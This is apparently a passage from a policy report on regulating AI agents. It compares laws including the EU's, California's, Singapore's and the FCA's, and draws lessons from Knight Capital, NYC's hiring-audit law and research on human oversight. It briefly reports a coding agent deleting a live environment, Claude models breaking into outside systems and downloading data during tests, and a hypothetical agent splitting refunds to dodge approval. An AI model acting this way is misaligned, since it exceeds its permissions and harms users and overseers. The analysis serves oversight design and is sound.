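In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published an advisory framework specifically for organisations that use AI agents. It recommends assessing and limiting an agent's risks before use, keeping people accountable, adding technical controls and helping users to act responsibly. Many of the measures came up in the discussion of the database agent's configuration, including narrow access to tools and data, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

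The framework covers the permissions that the EU's classification leaves out. But it is voluntary, so it mainly helps companies that want to be careful and do not know how. It does not stop a company that understands the risk from skipping a precaution because other people would bear the harm.

Britain has no general AI statute, and existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a parliamentary committee has called for a single statutory body to oversee AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, said in 2025 that it did not plan AI-specific rules because its existing rules applied.

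Those rules apply directly to deployers. If a bank used the refund agent to handle disputed payments, the bank would have to deliver good outcomes for retail customers whether a person or a machine made the decision. A senior manager could be personally accountable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This gives someone with authority over the agent's settings a strong reason to check them, and the FCA can ask what the manager did without knowing how the model works.

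The FCA's rules also cover the trading example. Firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems, limit their orders and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. These controls can contain one faulty agent but do little when 100 agents follow reasonable instructions and all sell together. Trading venues must also be able to halt trading during sharp price movements, which provides a market-wide safeguard. Regulators may have to adapt it if agents react faster or more similarly to one another than older programs do.

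A sector regulator can match its rules to the business, but it has less influence over a developer that sells the same model to banks, hospitals and shops. Sector regulation also leaves out businesses in sectors without a strong regulator, such as one that sells kettles.

For the shop's database agent, the most important European law is the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. It requires security suited to the risk, whatever technology the shop uses. If the agent sends customers' addresses to a stranger, the shop normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The leak would probably not be excused because the agent isn't high-risk under the AI Act.

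### Who pays after harm

The AI Act gives people no right to sue a company for breaking it, so they need other laws to claim compensation. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, including AI, and the developer of a model can be liable as the maker of a defective component.

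The directive makes it easier to sue over complex technology. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. This makes lawsuits more likely to succeed, which in Shavell's model gives companies more reason to take care.

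But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. If a household agent deletes someone's family photographs, that person may have a claim for the loss of data. A customer who loses only the price of a kettle has no claim under the directive, because it excludes purely financial loss. The shop cannot claim for a ruined customer database, since only individuals can claim and data used for work does not count. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the system provider.

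The directive is also aimed at manufacturers, so a shop that sets a payment limit wrongly is not normally liable under it, though it can be if it substantially modifies the product. The Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue people who use AI carelessly, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against careless deployers therefore depend mainly on national law.

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the refund agent falsely accuses a customer of fraud, neither the shop nor the developer can use the defense that the agent made its own decision.

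Under AB 316, the customer still has to prove a claim, and each company can argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the fault with someone else. The shop might argue that the developer hid a known weakness, and the developer might reply that the shop ignored its instructions. A court would settle that dispute, but neither company could blame the software as if it were an independent person.

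### The Amazon and Claude incidents under these laws

The next table applies these instruments to the interruption at Amazon, where the coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted a live environment, and to the Claude models' break-ins during security tests. It assumes that every instrument was already in force and that each incident had a sufficient connection to the country concerned. Some entries are judgements that a court or regulator might not share.

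| Instrument | Interruption at Amazon | Claude incidents | Does it address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably no duties, since maintaining software is not a listed use | Probably no duties, since security tests are not a listed use | No |
| EU AI Act, model rules | The model's developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Anthropic must assess cyber and loss-of-control risks, and may have to report | Partly: the model's behaviour, but not the access settings |
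| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A large developer must follow its safety plan; no incident report | The same duties for Anthropic, including for internal use; probably no incident report | Partly, depending on the plan |
| White House accord | None, since Amazon did not sign | Anthropic is to add controls on unexpected access and hire an auditor | Potentially, but voluntary |
| Singapore's framework | Advises Amazon to limit access and require approval for drastic actions | Advises Anthropic to limit and test the agents' access | Yes, but only as advice |
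| FCA rules | None for Amazon as a cloud supplier; banks must prepare for failures at suppliers | None | No |
| Product Liability Directive | Probably no claim, since businesses cannot sue under it | Probably no claim, for the same reason | No |
| AB 316 | If a customer sued, Amazon could not argue that Kiro acted autonomously | If an organisation sued, Anthropic could not argue that Claude acted autonomously | Indirectly, by making a successful lawsuit more likely |

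The high-risk category closest to Amazon's case is critical digital infrastructure, but it covers only safety components, a term the Omnibus narrowed to exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or efficiency. Losing a tool for viewing costs for 13 hours also would not count as a serious and irreversible disruption. The lack of a reporting duty is reasonable for an incident this small, since Amazon bore much of the harm and had its own reasons to fix the problem.

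The result would be harder to defend if a hospital gave a coding agent the same excessive permissions and the agent deleted patients' records. The harm would be far greater, but the high-risk duties might still not apply because the agent's intended purpose would still be software maintenance. Data protection and medical negligence law would then have to address most of the harm.

The AI Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before its release, which probably covers the Claude incidents involving the internal research model and the early version of Opus 4.6. Testing "in real world conditions" does fall under the Act, but Anthropic had intended a simulation and reached the real internet by accident. The exclusion would be weaker for a model already on sale, and downloading people's data might then count as a breach of fundamental rights and require a report.

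California's threshold is much higher. A critical safety incident generally means that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also qualify if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The break-ins would therefore probably not have required a report, although a regulator would want such a warning before a worse incident.

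None of the binding AI-specific rules in the table would clearly have required Anthropic and Irregular to check that the test environment had no internet connection. The rules for AI models would have covered Claude's recklessness, but they largely let Anthropic choose the safeguards. Irregular, which built the environments, has no distinct role under the EU AI Act's rules for AI models or the state laws. If one of the affected organisations sued in California, Anthropic could not use Claude's autonomy as a defence, but it could still argue that Irregular shared the fault.

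## Checking whether a rule reduces harm and what side effects it has

If the law had required Anthropic and Irregular to confirm that their test environment was offline, one of them might have signed a form saying so without noticing that it was connected to the internet. Rules for AI agents are too new to show how often companies meet a requirement on paper but miss the problem it was meant to catch. Older rules for automated systems have a track record, but each is only partly comparable to a rule for agents.

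### What an evaluation has to find out

Suppose a new rule requires a second person to approve every refund above $500. An evaluation should cover:

- compliance, or whether shops have added the approval step;
- practice, or whether the approvers actually look at the claims;
- harm, or whether fewer wrong refunds go out;
- side effects, such as agents that split a $900 refund into two payments, or honest customers who wait a week for their money.

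Compliance is the easiest measure to count but the weakest evidence of safety. Harm matters most, but measuring a rule's effect on it requires a comparison with similar businesses the rule doesn't cover. For example, after a rule starts, wrong refunds might fall from 40 to 20 per 10,000 at the shops it covers and from 40 to 28 at similar shops it doesn't, perhaps because newer models make fewer mistakes. The rule would then probably account for only 8 of the 20 fewer wrong refunds per 10,000.

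Official incident counts can make a successful rule look like a failure, because better reporting can raise the count while actual incidents fall. If a rule cuts the true number of incidents from 1,000 to 700, but a new reporting duty raises the share that companies report from 10% to 40%, the official count rises from 100 to 280.

### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a failure in its trading software, which contained no AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, explained the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

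Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that divides customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and hadn't tested the function again. When customers' orders reached the eighth server that morning, Power Peg started up and kept trading after they were complete, making more than 4 million trades from 212 orders.

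Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Later, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. It requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Brokers must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. All of these requirements had applied for eight months when Knight's router failed.

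The Knight case supports regulating configuration, because the missing precautions were simple and did not depend on the software's sophistication. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a double-check could have revealed the missed server. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that accumulated the unwanted shares, but had not linked it to anything that could stop trading. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million might have halted trading almost at once.

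Knight's accident is also a problem for the view that self-interest is enough to make firms install controls. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Report Card* (2014), from a research centre that often criticises regulation, objected that the SEC never explained why brokers lacked adequate financial incentives to install such controls themselves. Knight had a strong financial incentive to do so. The $12 million penalty it agreed to pay, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule, was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost. Knight seems to have failed to see the risk, and neither a large potential loss nor a fine necessarily corrects that failure.

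But the rule did not correct the problem either. Knight's initial assessment mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Employees disagreed about whether some later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. Because of a drafting mistake that nobody noticed, the certificate that the chief executive then signed stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied.

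In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

A broker can also have the required control but set it so loosely that it does nothing. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal more than 60 days of trading. The firm caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. Merrill Lynch cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating, so enforcement changed practice at this firm.

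None of this proves the rule failed overall, because enforcement cases show the brokers that had accidents and leave out any that avoided one because of the rule. The SEC could have planned a proper comparison in advance, but the Mercatus Center gave it a score of zero for setting goals or measures for judging the rule later. The Center suggested that exchanges' public lists of corrected erroneous trades could have provided some of the data.

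Such data would have helped to show whether the rule was worth its cost. The SEC had estimated continuing costs to firms of about $113 million a year. To offset that, the rule would have to prevent one loss the size of Knight's roughly every four years, if the whole loss counted as harm to society. Much of it probably shouldn't count, because the buyer gains when a trader sells too cheaply.

Researchers have measured some of the rule's side effects, which were better than expected. The SEC had predicted that slower orders would make shares harder to trade. Markets Media's *Market access rule debated* reports that Adam Afshar, who ran an automated trading firm, warned of a two-tier market in which brokers traded fast and their customers slowly. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* found that the checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. But the slowdown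 gave firms that quote prices to other traders more time to update their quotes when news arrived, so they lost less to faster traders and trading became cheaper for their customers. The study did not measure whether erroneous trades became rarer.

Knight's accident is a good guide to how agents can fail through permissions, limits and neglected alerts, but it is less useful for deciding how to test them. The defect in Power Peg was constant, and the SEC noted that retesting the code in 2005 could have exposed it. An agent can pass a test and then mishandle a nearly identical case, so a rule for agents would need to require repeated tests and limits that work even when a test misses something.

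### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, puts its duties on deployers. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test them for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish the results and notify applicants.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search employers' websites for these audits and notices in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

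The study cannot show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and have different duties, depending on how each described its decisions. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is complying.

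Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools more widely but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The audits that employers did publish looked reassuring, perhaps misleadingly so. They reported impact ratios, meaning each group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool advances 20% of male applicants and 15% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Only 9 of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

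Employers have a reason to do this. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but publishing a low one could help someone sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the law could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, so an employer might sensibly prefer the fine.

The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The search also took place a few months after the law took effect. Compliance may have improved since then, but the city's checks don't reliably show whether it has.

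DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a New York State Comptroller audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so a low number of complaints did not show that employers were complying. The department has agreed to carry out most of the auditors' recommendations.

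Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and would put all audits in one public collection. The same approach would suit agents. If a rule covered any agent able to delete customers' records, an inspector could check an agent's permissions to see whether the rule applied. A shop could escape a rule limited to agents working "without human supervision" by having an employee approve everything without reading it.

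Local Law 144 mainly requires disclosure and allows tools with very poor impact ratios. Its weak results are therefore little evidence of whether a direct safety requirement, such as a limit on what an agent can delete, would reduce harm. They better illustrate what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them.

### Requiring a person to oversee the system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that an official be able to overrule the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system and weigh other evidence. Green argues that research supports none of these approaches.

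An organization can easily satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve everything. Letting people overrule an algorithm helps only if they know when to do it, and usually they don't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces over-reliance on automated advice but doesn't eliminate it.

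Green also cites contrary evidence from a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of an algorithm's mistakes.

Green also argues that an oversight requirement can do harm, because it makes a bad system look safe and gives its owners someone to blame. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, yet said afterwards that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a poor investigation. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined, although the chief and the companies that supplied the system had made the decisions that put it into use.

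The main reply is that oversight can be designed well and tested. Green accepts that it is unclear how much oversight can improve, and mentions evidence that people do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The approval experiments described earlier are consistent with both views, since most of Anthropic's testers missed the danger, but a more informative screen helped the volunteers in another study. A law that only requires a human approver would allow the less informative screen too.

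Green remains doubtful, since overseers have to check a system adopted because it outperforms them. This objection is strong for predictions about crime, where nobody can know the right answer at the time, but weaker for many decisions about agents. An employee may be worse than the agent at merging 3,000 duplicate records and still know that a customer list shouldn't leave the company. However, most of Green's evidence concerns people who judge one recommendation at a time, and an agent's long series of quick actions is probably harder to follow.

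Green proposes that public agencies justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. It would be reasonable to require the same evidence from a shop that uses an AI agent for refunds, though requiring public approval would be absurd. The shop could easily test its oversight by slipping 50 false claims into an employee's ordinary work and counting how many get through.

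### Side effects that have happened and those that might

What happened to the Detroit detective is an example of what Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, calls a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A person with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation, just as part of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

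Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped. Newspapers blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

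An approval rule for agents could also shift blame to the employee who approves their actions, because it records who clicked "yes". If an employee has 40 seconds for each request and approves a disastrous one, the manager who set that pace can point to the click. Blame has shifted this way after accidents, but the claim that oversight rules make this more common is still a prediction.

| Side effect | Evidence | Status |
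|---|---|---|
| Paperwork takes the place of safety | Knight's reviews and certificate; Merrill Lynch's useless limits | Documented |
| Blame shifts to the nearest worker | Three Mile Island and the Detroit arrest | Documented after accidents, predicted as an effect of oversight rules |
| Companies relabel incidents as user error to avoid reporting them | An incentive, but no confirmed case | Predicted |
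| Companies move their use outside the rule's scope | One employer stopped using hiring tools for New York jobs | Documented once, extent unknown |
| Companies withhold bad results | Auditors' accounts of unpublished bias audits | Documented in interviews |
| Work slows down | Slower orders under the Market Access Rule, though trading became cheaper | Documented |

Amazon probably had no duty to report its interruption, so calling it "user error" is not an example of relabelling an incident to avoid reporting it. The incentive to relabel incidents will be stronger once the EU's reporting duties for high-risk systems apply.

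Moving outside a rule's scope can sometimes reduce harm. If the employer that gave up its hiring tools had been using biased ones, the law did some good. But the people who now read the applications may be more biased than the software, and Local Law 144 does not require anyone to test them for bias.

### What to measure in the first two years

Suppose a rule covers companies whose agents can delete or share customers' personal records. The rule requires these companies to block access that a task does not need, have a person approve permanent deletions, and be able to restore a deleted record within a day. The regulator should start collecting data six months before the rule takes effect. It could then apply the rule to a randomly chosen half of the companies in the first year and to the rest in the second. That way, any improvement in AI models during the first year would benefit both halves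 equally.

| Measurement | How to get it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Inspect a random sample of companies that say they are exempt | Many of their agents can delete or share records |
| Compliance | Inspect settings at random, then have a second team repeat some inspections | The second team finds many more faults |
| Access limits | Tell the agent, in a test copy, to open records it does not need | The software lets it |
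| Oversight | Plant unsafe requests among real ones, without warning and with a safeguard that stops them taking effect | Approvers accept most of them |
| Recovery | Delete an invented customer and ask for the record back | It takes more than a day |
| Harm | Count wrong deletions and disclosures per 100,000 runs, from randomly sampled logs and customers' complaints | No difference between the two halves in the first year |
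| Relabelling | Have outsiders re-examine a sample of "user error" cases | The agent's behaviour contributed to many of them |
| Blame and delay | Record who was disciplined and how long customers waited | Only approvers face discipline, or waits grow sharply |

Serious incidents will be too rare to show within two years whether a rule reduces harm. Suppose 500 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a major leak. Without the rule, we would expect about ten leaks over two years. If the rule halved every company's risk from the first day, we would expect five. But even if the rule had no effect, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer leaks. If it did halve the risk, there would still be about a 38% chance of seeing more than five.

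Planted requests give an answer much sooner. Suppose the regulator sends one to each of 200 companies where the rule applies and 200 where it does not. If approvers stop 80% in the first group and 60% in the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Companies will learn what the tests look like, so the regulator has to keep changing them. It should also publish in advance which results would lead it to tighten, rewrite or repeal the rule. For example, if approvers improve but wrong deletions stay as common, the deletions are probably happening in actions that never reach an approver, and the rule should put more weight on limiting what agents can access.
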